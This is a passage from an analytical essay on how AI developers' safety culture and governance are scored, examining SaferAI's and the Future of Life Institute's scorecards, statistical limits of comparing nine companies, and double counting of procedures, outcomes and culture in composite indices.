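In the nuclear study, accidents to staff were the only measure with no significant link to the overall survey score in either year, although the 2011 result narrowly missed significance. The meta-analyses measured this same kind of accident. The two bodies of research concern different kinds of safety, although they report correlations of similar size and Morrow and colleagues take this as a sign that they agree. A plant can be good at preventing falls from ladders and poor at looking after its reactor. Severe harm from AI would be more like a reactor accident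 than a fall from a ladder, because most of the victims would be people outside the company.

There is also little evidence about serious injuries. When Beus and colleagues looked only at studies that excluded minor injuries, climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.24 in studies that included them. The lower figure comes from two samples totalling 50 groups, far too few to show that climate matters less for serious harm. Even in these samples, the injuries were only serious enough to need more than first aid.

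Predictions also weakened as the period after the survey grew longer. The studies counted injuries for nine months on average. Researchers studying rare events have to wait much longer, and by then a company may have new managers and a different climate.

### Procedures, governance ratings and results

Most scorecards for AI developers rely on procedures and governance. *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) tested whether good procedures lead to good results in medicine by comparing heart attack treatment at 962 American hospitals. Its process measures included whether patients received aspirin and other standard drugs, how quickly doctors restored blood flow to the heart, and whether smokers were advised to quit. The outcome was the share of patients aged 66 or over who died within 30 days, adjusted for how ill they were initially.

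Together, the process measures explained 6.0 per cent of the differences in death rates between hospitals. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, no stronger than many of the correlations for culture. Hospitals that scored well on one drug measure tended to score well on the others (all the correlations between them were 0.40 or higher), so several of the process measures partly overlapped.

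Treatments can work even when how often hospitals use them barely predicts their death rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug reduces deaths from 12 in every 100 patients to 10. A hospital that gives it to 90 per cent of its patients will have 10.2 deaths per 100, and one that gives it to 95 per cent will have 10.1. The drug saves lives in both hospitals, but the difference in use is too small to help much in predicting which has the lower death rate. The same could be true of safety tests for AI models. If nearly all developers run them, a score for running them will barely distinguish one company from another, however useful the tests are.

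After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron and others like it, investors bought ratings of how well companies were governed. Some of the firms selling these ratings claimed they could have warned of such collapses. *Rating the ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) concluded that the ratings do not give shareholders useful information.

These details come from Daines, Gow and Larcker's 2008 working paper, an earlier version of the article. The paper compared four firms' ratings from the end of 2005 with what later happened to the rated companies, including shareholder lawsuits and corrections to published accounts. The ratings barely agreed with one another. Two of them had a correlation of 0.48, but the other five pairs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.08. One of the four firms looked mainly at accounting risk, which explains some of the disagreement. If the other three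 were all trying to measure the quality of governance, at least some of them measured it badly.

The governance ratings predicted trouble only modestly at best. Daines and colleagues compared 1,489 companies, 108 of which later had to correct their accounts. They first tried to predict which ones would do so from ordinary financial facts such as size and debt, and flagged 98 companies, of which 11 made corrections. When they added the governance rating that seemed best at predicting corrections, they flagged 240 companies, of which 28 made corrections. The rating helped them find more of the troubled companies, but they had to flag many more companies to do so, and about one in nine of those flagged made corrections either way.

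The best-known rating, from Institutional Shareholder Services, had almost no predictive power. The company said it had run more than 4,000 statistical tests relating governance features to measures of risk and performance, and it weighted each feature by how well it matched companies' past results. Daines and colleagues warn that a formula fitted this way can fail to predict anything even if it explains past results very well. Tuning the weights of an AI scorecard until the "right" companies rank highest carries the same risk.

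The accounting-based rating did best overall. It predicted both lawsuits and corrections to accounts, and companies that scored well on it later earned higher profits. Unlike the other ratings, it drew mainly on financial figures, which reflect what companies do more closely than a list of board committees does.

Daines and colleagues add that governance may still matter and that the raters may have failed to measure it. In Stanford GSB's *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?*, Larcker asks about governance, "can you measure it without even talking to the companies being rated?" The ratings still had influence, and the working paper cites a survey in which company directors named Institutional Shareholder Services as the third most important outside influence on their boards. In *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*, Gwynne quotes Gow advising companies to question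 whether it is worth taking steps to improve their ratings.

### Nine companies and no disasters

Suppose somebody surveyed staff at the nine AI companies that the Future of Life Institute grades and compared the average answers with a count of safety incidents at each. To find out whether a correlation *r* from *n* companies could be chance, statisticians calculate:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

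With nine companies, a correlation is significant at the 5 per cent level only if it is stronger than about 0.67 in either direction (|*t*| > 2.365). A correlation that strong would account for 44 per cent of the differences between companies, about three times as much as Christian and colleagues found for organisations in other industries. With the 63 sites of the nuclear study, a correlation of 0.25 is significant.

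If the true correlation for AI developers were −0.39, a study of nine companies would detect it only about one time in six. Detecting it four times out of five would take around 50 companies. Small samples have already been a problem in offshore oil and gas research. Morrow and colleagues describe a study of 13 installations in which those with better safety climates tended to have fewer accidents, as expected, but none of the correlations was significant.

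A significant result from nine companies would also be hard to trust. Only a correlation of 0.67 or more would be significant, so any significant correlation would probably be larger than the true one. A researcher who tested enough correlations could also find a significant one by chance. The nuclear survey compared nine aspects of culture with eleven outcomes, which makes 99 correlations for a single year. If culture were unrelated to all of the outcomes, about five of these correlations would still be significant, and each would look strong because there are only nine companies.

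The companies also differ in wealth, age and country, and nine companies are too few to separate the effects of these differences from that of culture. Repeating the survey every year for five years would give 45 observations, but most would repeat the first nine, because a company's culture and its way of counting incidents change slowly.

The outcomes that matter most are catastrophes of the kind that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent, and no developer has yet caused one. Because all nine companies have a count of zero, the correlation between culture scores and catastrophes cannot be calculated. Their clean records do not show that they are equally safe. If one company has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1 per cent chance, the first is ten times as dangerous, yet there is about a 90 per cent chance that neither will cause one in a decade.

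Researchers could measure less serious events instead of catastrophes, as they do with reactor shutdowns in the nuclear industry. But every nuclear plant reports the same figures to the regulator, which counts shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of an hour of operation for calculating such a rate.

Because there are few AI companies to compare, researchers could study teams instead, and a large AI developer has plenty of them. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.38 between safety climate and accidents across 231 work groups in seven samples. The outcomes in an AI study could be events that happen often enough to count, such as safety tests that finish after the launch they were meant to inform. The study would need the company's cooperation, and it could show whether teams with a better safety climate do safer work, but not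 which company is safer.

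## Scoring companies from what they publish

Assessors who cannot study a company's teams from inside can still read what the company publishes, and three scorecards of AI developers rely mainly on this material. SaferAI scores only the text of safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade each company on a wider range of evidence, including news reports and the company's answers to a questionnaire. AI Lab Watch, run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also considered evidence beyond the frameworks, such as published safety research, but he last updated it in September 2025.

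### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses twelve companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and did so. It uses 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped into four dimensions (identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance), each worth a quarter of the total score.

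A framework can score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. A company that never mentions the subject gets 0, and one that describes a structured approach with important gaps gets 50. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

The totals were low. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33 and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational because they describe what an industry with decades of practice would do. But a company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall comes from omitting what at least one competitor has already put in writing.

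The shortfall was largest in governance, where the median score was 20 per cent, though a company that combined the best existing passages would score 75. Many of the missing pieces belong to the three lines of defence. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and SaferAI could not tell whether that officer makes the decisions or challenges the people who do. Only G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had a proper risk committee of managers. Companies were much readier to describe how they reach a decision than to say who could challenge it. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, while seven scored 0 for internal audit.

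Within governance, decision-making counts for 25 per cent. Audit, oversight, and advice and challenge count for 20 per cent each, culture for 10 and transparency for 5. Culture's share of the total score is therefore:

0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025

A perfect score for culture adds 2.5 points to a company's total out of 100. If two companies scored 20 per cent on everything else, the one with a perfect culture score would total 22 and the one with a zero would total 19.5. Few readers would guess from those totals that their cultures had been rated so differently.

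A low weight may be sensible, because SaferAI can judge culture only from what a company says about itself. But even 2.5 points can change the ranking, because many companies have similar totals. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. If Google DeepMind's framework had matched the culture score of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it would have gained about 1.2 points and overtaken Meta.

### The sentences that earned marks for culture

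SaferAI divides culture into three criteria of equal weight, so each can add about 0.8 points to a company's total.

The "tone from the top" score depends on whether a company's framework expresses a strong commitment to managing risk. Four companies, including xAI, received 50 per cent, the highest score given. xAI wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models", and it acknowledged dangers such as weapons development and loss of control. This shows that xAI approved the wording, but staff would learn more about the company's priorities from what their managers did the last time a test ran late.

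For "risk culture", SaferAI looks for a commitment to build one, or for components such as training and safety drills. NVIDIA got the highest mark, 75 per cent, for its passage on risk-aware daily work and for its interviews of engineers and regular drills. Anthropic got 50 per cent for compulsory training in information security, and xAI got the same for proposing to survey its employees. The survey would ask for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as gains in capability. The answers would be forecasts and would not show whether anybody at xAI feels able to delay a launch.

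The frameworks contain more definite promises about "speak-up culture", which covers whistleblowing procedures. Anthropic scored 90 per cent. Its staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously to the officer responsible for it, and the company promised a policy to protect them from retaliation and to take complaints about that officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. xAI scored 75 per cent for allowing anonymous reports and promising protection from retaliation. Promises like these are better evidence than statements of concern because employees would notice if a company broke them.

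xAI scored 58 per cent for culture overall, second only to Anthropic's 63, and SaferAI listed a "relatively strong overall safety culture" among xAI's highlights. xAI scored so low on the rest of governance that culture made up more than a third of its governance score, despite having a tenth of the weight.

The same study notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 came out in July 2025. SaferAI based xAI's marks for culture on a version of the framework published a month later, in August. An earlier draft had also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The August version left those thresholds out.

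SaferAI could not deduct marks for any of this conduct, because it takes frameworks at face value. It acknowledges that it may overrate companies that do much less than they promise, and underrate those that don't describe their good internal practices. Its 2024 ratings used all of a company's public documents. It later narrowed the scope because large companies publish more than small ones, and because a research paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped.

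On most criteria, a company also gets credit for having a process, however bad the process is. A developer could set a capability threshold too high to catch anything, or commit to outside audits and hire auditors who lack the expertise. The scores are also partly a matter of judgement. One researcher made the initial assessment of governance, including culture, for all twelve companies, and two others then checked every score for consistency. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

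### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute uses more kinds of evidence. For the summer edition of its index, published in July 2026, it collected material on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. This included system cards, benchmark results, press investigations and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts on AI and its governance then gave each company one letter grade per domain, grading only the domains they knew well. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall grade.

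Governance and accountability is one of the six domains, so it determines a sixth of the overall grade. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. One reviewer might grade governance mostly on a company's legal structure and another mostly on how it treats whistleblowers, and the average would combine grades for two different things. The average can also hide disagreement, since two As and two Fs produce the same C as four Cs. Readers cannot tell which happened because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

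The table compares the governance grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which did not cover the French company Mistral.

| Company | Governance, winter 2025 | Governance, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C− |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | F |
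| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | – | F |

Small changes in these grades may mean little. One member of the panel was new in the summer, and a letter grade can make a tiny difference look important. OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, for instance, and that was enough to turn its C+ into a C. (One sentence in the summer report still gives it a C+.)

Three of the domain's four indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company makes public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers legal structure and ownership, including facts that no safety framework would contain. For example, xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a company with a formal duty to the public, in May 2024, but was still claiming that status in court a year later.

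Whistleblowing is a narrow basis for judging governance, let alone culture, because people mostly turn to it when ordinary reporting has failed. In the example of the late test, the tester who found the fault would tell the risk team, and the outcome would then depend on whether the team could delay the launch. The institute assesses who holds such powers in a separate domain on safety frameworks, which raises the problem of overlap between scored domains.

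The indicator closest to culture covers how companies treat people who speak up. The institute's description of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No such survey appears in any of the nine companies' entries, which mostly list lawsuits, dismissals, leaks and press reports.

This evidence depends heavily on a company's size and on how closely journalists follow it. Google's entry includes a sales employee's claim that the company retaliated against her for reporting a manager's behaviour towards clients. Her claims were unrelated to AI, and a judge dismissed them. The institute found no reported cases for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought that left little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. All three companies received failing grades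 in this domain, mainly because they had shown no evidence of a working system.

The Future of Life Institute admits that its AI Safety Index, by focusing on practices it can observe and document, may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The institute also says that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

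### Meta's policy and Meta's conduct

Scoring a company's policies separately from its record can show that the two conflict. The institute judged the quality of whistleblowing policies by rating each company from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, most of them from international standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company averaged more than 1.0. Meta earned full marks for its list of forbidden forms of retaliation and for protecting staff who report breaches of its safety framework.

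Meta has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, who wrote a memoir about her time there. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. According to the institute, her lawyer says he cannot promote the book either. The institute considers Meta's policy scores reasonable but thinks that this case and other "suppression of dissent" undermine them.

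The case concerns a memoir by a policy executive, so it is indirect evidence of how Meta would treat an engineer who reported a dangerous model. But an engineer deciding whether to speak up would probably know about the penalties and might give them more weight than the policy.

One of the 29 points is whether a company states that such agreements cannot prevent people from reporting safety problems. Meta scored 0 on this, a warning sign in the policy itself, while Anthropic and Google scored 9 and OpenAI scored 7. Averaging all 29 scores hides that 0, even though an assessor may learn more from it than from most of the 10s.

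Companies could publish better evidence. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens release yearly statistics on their internal whistleblowing systems. An AI developer could report how many concerns staff raised, how many were anonymous, how long investigations took and what changed as a result. All nine AI companies scored 0 for tracking such figures. These figures would need to be read as carefully as incident counts, but producing several years of consistent figures would be harder for a company than writing a paragraph about its values.

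### Why the raters disagree

Of the five companies that both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rated, both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. They order the other two differently, and AI Lab Watch, whose scores SaferAI reports, ranks those two in the same order as the institute.

| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's study | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |
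| Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | C (2.08) | D (1.10) |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

*Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, examines why six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance often disagree about the same company. It attributes 56 per cent of the disagreement to assessing the same thing in different ways (measurement), 38 per cent to including different things (scope), and 6 per cent to differences in how important raters consider each thing (weight).

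Much of the disagreement between the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI about Meta and Google DeepMind comes from what each rater scores. The Future of Life Institute gives credit for technical safety research, and it counted 40 relevant publications by Google DeepMind since 2023 and 9 by Meta. SaferAI gives no credit for research and scores only each company's framework. Meta's framework better explained how its models might lead to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

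Different weights could also reverse the order. SaferAI gives each of its four dimensions 25 per cent, but it would not be obviously wrong to give 40 per cent to risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring, and 20 per cent to each of the others. Google DeepMind would then score about 22 per cent and Meta about 21.

The effect of measurement is clearest in whistleblowing, which both organisations assess. The table's first column of scores gives SaferAI's marks for speak-up culture, and the second gives the institute's averages for the quality of whistleblowing policies.

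| Company | Speak-up culture (0–100%) | Policy quality (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 5.6 |
| Meta | 0% | 4.7 |

xAI is second in one column and far behind everybody else in the other. Google DeepMind and Meta score nothing in the first and do fairly well in the second. The main reason is that the organisations read different documents. Google covers whistleblowing in its code of conduct and gave the institute further details in the survey, but Google DeepMind's framework says nothing on the subject. OpenAI lost marks with SaferAI because its framework contains no promise not to retaliate, yet the institute gave OpenAI's separate whistleblowing policy full marks for its rules against retaliation. xAI put its promises in the framework and has published no full policy.

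Two competent assessors who had read real documents could therefore give opposite answers about how safe a worried employee would be at xAI and Google DeepMind, and neither column shows what would happen to that employee.

For the safety frameworks domain of its index, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, but its own reviewers did the grading. In summer 2026 they gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, whereas SaferAI had rated Meta higher. Both companies had revised their frameworks since SaferAI's ratings, so the two groups graded slightly different texts, but some of the difference probably comes from judgement.

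Berg and his colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences its marks in particular categories. This could affect the institute's reviewers, since they know which company they are grading and give one grade for a whole domain. SaferAI's researchers also knew the companies' names, but they had to support each score with a quotation and a reason, which limits the influence of a general impression.

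The two scorecards agree much more closely overall than the corporate governance ratings that Daines and colleagues examined, which were barely correlated. But this agreement is only limited evidence that the scores are accurate, because both organisations depend largely on what companies choose to disclose, and one borrows indicators from the other. If a company describes itself misleadingly, both scorecards may be wrong in the same way.

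### The case for scorecards

Despite these weaknesses, scorecards let outsiders compare companies in a way the companies' own publications do not. Each developer's framework uses its own terms for things such as risk levels and committees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies the same 65 questions to all of them, which makes the gaps obvious. If OpenAI can describe an advisory group that reviews risks before a release, another developer will struggle to argue that such a commitment is impossible.

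Readers can also check SaferAI's reasoning. For all 780 combinations of company and criterion, it published a score, the relevant quotations, an explanation and suggestions for improvement, more than 100,000 words in total. For example, xAI received 50 per cent for a survey about the future of AI, which SaferAI counted as evidence of culture. A reader who disagrees can change that score to 0 and recalculate the total, which falls by about 0.4 points. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and the companies' survey answers, so readers can judge the material themselves, but they cannot trace how the reviewers reached a grade.

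Scorecards can also prompt companies to disclose new information. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute called the participation of five leading companies in the institute's survey a win for transparency. Much of what outsiders know about whistleblowing rules at Google and Meta comes from those companies' survey answers. But companies can stop answering, as xAI did in 2026.

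It is less certain that scorecards make companies behave better. SaferAI argues that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. It cites four works for this, but none is about AI developers. Three concern corporate reputation in general, and the fourth is a study of contraceptive knowledge among adolescents in Nigeria, presumably cited by mistake.

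The record since 2025 is mixed. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index after publishing a more detailed framework, but nobody has shown that the index caused the improvement. The top three companies' scores fell slightly over the same period. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the summer edition's finding that the largest developers had weakened key commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development despite bad grades, although the scorecards made the retreat easier to see.

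Companies may also respond to scorecards by improving their documents more than their conduct. SaferAI recognises that companies may make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Culture scores are especially vulnerable to this because a few sentences about values are easy to add. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework included safety drills, and SaferAI notes that the company would have scored higher if it had kept them in the text. OpenAI could gain those marks by restoring the text, before holding any drills.

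## Counting procedures and their results twice

An assessor who reads a paragraph about safety drills can give it marks as a procedure and again as a sign of good culture. This is the simplest form of double counting, in which the same evidence appears under two headings. Suppose a whistleblowing policy decides half of a company's governance grade and a tenth of its grade for safety frameworks, and each grade makes up a sixth of the total. The policy's weight in the total is then:

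0.5 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.10

If the assessor counted the policy only under governance, its weight would be 0.083. The difference is small, and counting the policy under one heading would remove it.

Overlap is harder to remove when an assessor scores both a cause and its effect. A developer that tests thoroughly finds more faults before launch, so its models tend to cause fewer incidents afterwards. The test records and incident reports are separate evidence, but thorough testing improves both scores.

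Culture suffers most from another kind of overlap, between a hidden trait and the signs of it. Outsiders can rarely observe culture, so an assessor may infer it from a company's procedures and results and then score it beside them. Suppose procedures (P), outcomes (O) and culture (C) each get a third of the weight, and the assessor estimates culture by averaging the other two scores:

S = (P + O + C) ÷ 3, where C = (P + O) ÷ 2

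S = (P + O) ÷ 2

The scorecard lists three scores, but culture has dropped out of the formula, so the total is the same as it would be with the other two. If the assessor infers culture from procedures alone (C = P), the total becomes two thirds procedures and one third outcomes, and still contains no separate information about culture.

### A better result and a lower rank

Scoring a cause beside its effect can change which company comes first. Suppose an assessor scores procedures and outcomes out of 100 and gives them equal weight:

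S = 0.5P + 0.5O

Suppose also that outcomes depend partly on procedures and partly on everything else (T), such as the engineers' skill, the kind of customers a company has, and luck:

O = 0.6P + 0.4T

Putting the second formula into the first gives:

S = 0.5P + 0.5(0.6P + 0.4T) = 0.8P + 0.2T

The assessor chose equal weights, but a point on procedures now adds four times as much to the score as a point on everything else. Comparing two hypothetical developers shows the effect.

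| Developer | Procedures (P) | Everything else (T) | Outcomes (O) | Score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 64 | 72 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 66 | 58 |

Developer B has the slightly better outcomes and scores 14 points lower.

Whether this ranking is wrong depends on what T consists of. If T is luck, and both companies can expect an average T of 50 next year, A's expected outcome is 68 and B's is 50, so A should rank first. If T is mostly lasting skill, B will probably do slightly better again, and the ranking would mislead a hospital choosing between them.

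Weights can mislead even when neither measure causes the other. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, giving each a third of the weight. The three scores are equally spread out, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching and for administration, and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching matters almost three times as much as publishing, even though the two have equal weights.

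Paruolo and colleagues compared stated weights with actual influence in six indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. The stated weights hardly ever matched the actual influence.

### When a second measure helps

There is a good argument for scoring both procedures and outcomes. An assessor may use them only to estimate how safe a company is, which nobody can observe directly. Each is an imperfect sign of safety, and using both can give a better estimate than using either alone.

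To see how much better, suppose that true safety has a variance of 1 across companies. (Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean.) The procedures score equals true safety plus an error with a variance of 1. The outcomes score equals true safety plus an error with a variance of 4, because luck affects outcomes more. True safety and both errors follow bell curves, and the errors are unrelated to true safety.

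The inverse of a variance is called precision, and when errors are unrelated to each other, the precisions add up. With only the procedures score, the uncertainty that remains about a company's safety (V) is:

1 ÷ V = 1/1 + 1/1 = 2, so V = 0.50

With the outcomes score as well, it is:

1 ÷ V = 1/1 + 1/1 + 1/4 = 2.25, so V = 0.44

Outcomes therefore improve the estimate, though only by about a ninth. The assessor also has to combine the two scores properly, which here means giving procedures four times the weight of outcomes, since their precision is four times as high. A plain average of the two scores has an error variance of (1 + 4) ÷ 4 = 1.25, which gives:

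1 ÷ V = 1/1 + 1/1.25 = 1.8, so V = 0.56

An assessor who simply averaged the two would know less about the company than one who ignored outcomes altogether.

The benefit also depends on the errors being unrelated. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, is then:

0.5 × √1 × √4 = 1

This equals the variance of the procedures error. It means that the outcomes error consists of the whole procedures error plus some separate noise with a variance of 3:

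- procedures score = true safety + error
- outcomes score = true safety + error + noise = procedures score + noise

An assessor who already knows the procedures score gains nothing from the outcomes score, which adds only noise, so V stays at 0.50.

Measures of AI developers could have related errors. In the example of the late test, the company could run its biological test on Wednesday without fixing the known fault. An assessor who trusted the system card would credit the company for running the test and the model for passing it, so the faulty test would inflate both scores. Incident reports from customers would be a better second measure because their errors have other causes.

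### What the score is for

The formula in which procedures cause outcomes can describe the same two companies as the formula in which both are signs of hidden safety. Which one should guide the scoring depends on what the score is for.

A score meant to reward effort should be based on a company's procedures, because the company controls them. Adding outcomes would reward the same effort twice and make the score depend partly on luck. A score based on procedures alone could help a regulator decide whether a company had done what the law requires, but a company could earn full marks and still release a harmful model.

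Outcomes are more direct evidence than procedures of how safe a company's products are now. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) says that indices "too often" mix inputs and outputs. Its example is an innovation index that adds spending on research to the number of new products. To measure innovation performance, the handbook recommends including only the number of new products, or that number per unit of spending. By the same reasoning, safety testing would not belong in a score for present safety if assessors could measure harm well. They can't, so they have a reason to use testing as a substitute where data on outcomes are missing or very noisy.

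A forecast of future harm can use any measure that predicts it. A company's past outcomes come from models it has already released, while its procedures will also apply to the next one, so both may deserve some weight even if one causes the other. Double counting is less of a worry here because the weights reflect how well each measure predicts harm, and a statistician can estimate them together from past data. Such data do not exist for AI developers, at least for catastrophes. Medicine has far more data, but even there, hospitals' use of the standard procedures for treating heart attacks explained only 6 per cent of the differences in their death rates.

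Most readers of a scorecard probably want it to serve all three purposes. But if an assessor gives procedures and outcomes equal weight without choosing a purpose, the score won't serve any of them particularly well.

### What culture adds

Culture affects outcomes partly through procedures. A company that takes safety seriously gives its testers enough time and acts on what they find. But culture also affects what people do when no procedure applies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an improvement of 10 points in culture raises the procedures score by 5 points. Each of those points adds 0.6 points to outcomes, as before, which makes 3 points. Culture adds another 2 points to outcomes directly. Its total effect per point is:

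0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5

Of the 5 points that outcomes gain, 3 come through procedures and 2 are left over.

If the assessor gives a third of the weight each to culture, procedures and outcomes, the same improvement adds (10 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 6.7 points to the total. Only 3.3 of those points come from culture's own weight, so culture counts twice as much as the assessor intended. This happens even if the assessor has measured culture perfectly, without inferring any of it.

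A chief executive deciding whether to spend money on culture should look at its total effect on safety, including the effect of better procedures. An assessor who has already scored the procedures needs only the effect that culture has apart from them. In the late-test case, the policy did not cover a half-finished test, so two companies with the same record of following it could easily have made different decisions that week.

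The leftover part probably varies in size. It may be close to zero in a month when every situation fits a procedure, and large in a month when a model turns out to have an ability nobody planned for. Ordinary months are far more common, so most of the data would come from them and would understate the leftover part.

The size of culture's apparent effect also depends on how well the assessor has scored procedures. If every company gets full marks for running a test, however carelessly, the difference between careful and careless testing will look like an effect of culture. Better measures of procedures would remove this part of the apparent effect. What remained would more closely reflect how a company handles situations its rules do not cover.

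### Parts and symptoms

Correlation between indicators can be a problem or a good sign, depending on whether they are formative or reflective. Formative indicators are parts of the thing being scored, as wages, pensions and rental income are parts of a household's income. They don't need to be correlated, but leaving one out makes the total wrong. Reflective indicators are effects of the thing being scored, as fever, aches and shivering are effects of flu. They should appear together, so a doctor can miss one and still make the diagnosis.

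Many measures of governance are formative. A committee that can stop a launch, an internal audit team and a risk officer each do a different job, and a company can have one without the others, so leaving out the committee would change what the score means. Staff answers about safety, by contrast, are mostly reflective. People who think their managers would accept a delay will probably also say they can report a fault without fear, because both answers come from the same experience of the company.

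Reflective indicators of culture should therefore correlate, and it is a concern if they don't. Strong agreement between ten survey questions makes their average more reliable, unless the questions merely repeat one another. A strong correlation between two formative indicators is more ambiguous. The assessor may have counted one part twice, or companies that have one part may usually have the other.

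A measure such as a completed biological test is both part of the safety work a company has done and a sign of a culture that takes such work seriously. An assessor can justify using the test either way, but one who uses it both ways and adds the results counts it twice.

The OECD handbook explains that if an index includes two measures of the same thing, with weights w₁ and w₂, that thing gets a total weight of w₁ + w₂. Builders of indices have often responded by keeping only measures with low correlations, or by giving correlated ones less weight. The handbook warns against doing this mechanically, since different measures of one subject nearly always correlate somewhat. It suggests using a rule of thumb to decide when a correlation is a sign of double counting, but gives no threshold. It also advises builders to consider, as well as the correlations, what each indicator means in relation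 to the others and to the subject of the index.

This advice is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision to the assessor. Discarding reflective indicators because they correlate would remove the repeated readings that make a measure reliable. When one indicator measures a cause and another its effect, a low correlation doesn't rule out double counting. Procedures could correlate only modestly with outcomes because outcomes are noisy, and the score would still credit procedures both directly and through their effect on outcomes.

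Equal weights can also create an unintended imbalance. The OECD handbook points out that if every indicator has the same weight, a dimension with more indicators counts for more. An assessor who uses nine equally weighted indicators for testing and one for the power to stop a launch gives testing nine times as much weight, perhaps only because companies publish more about it.

### "Triple counting" in AI Lab Watch

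Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, raised the problem when Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024. The scorecard's section on training gave companies points for having someone work on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Hendrycks objected that this looked like "triple counting", because the item was closely related to the sections on scalable alignment and the company's alignment research programme. He added that a company could earn the points without using the technique on the large models it trained and released.

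His objection combines two problems. The first is that if one team's research earned points in three sections, the assessor counted the same evidence three times. A close association between sections is not enough to show that this happened, since a company could do three separate kinds of work for the same reason. The second is that the research might never have affected a product. This problem is more serious for anyone who wants to know how safe the models are, because counting the research only once would still have rewarded it.

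Stein-Perlman welcomed the criticism in general but disputed some of the facts. He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, so the criticism applies to the 2024 version.

### Culture in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute covers culture in two of its six domains, under a "Culture" heading in the material on safety frameworks and through an indicator of reporting culture in the domain on governance and accountability. The two domains share much of their evidence. Both cover Anthropic's rules on anonymous reporting, retaliation and non-disparagement agreements, and both cite the same Californian provisions protecting staff who report dangers. OpenAI's entry under frameworks refers readers to the governance domain for details of its whistleblowing policy.

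Reviewers use the indicators as they see fit, so no one can calculate how much extra weight whistleblowing gets. The effect on the total may be small, since culture is only one of six headings under risk governance, which is one of four indicators in the frameworks domain. The overlap also goes beyond culture, because under frameworks reviewers consider who owns risks and who oversees them, which many people would call governance.

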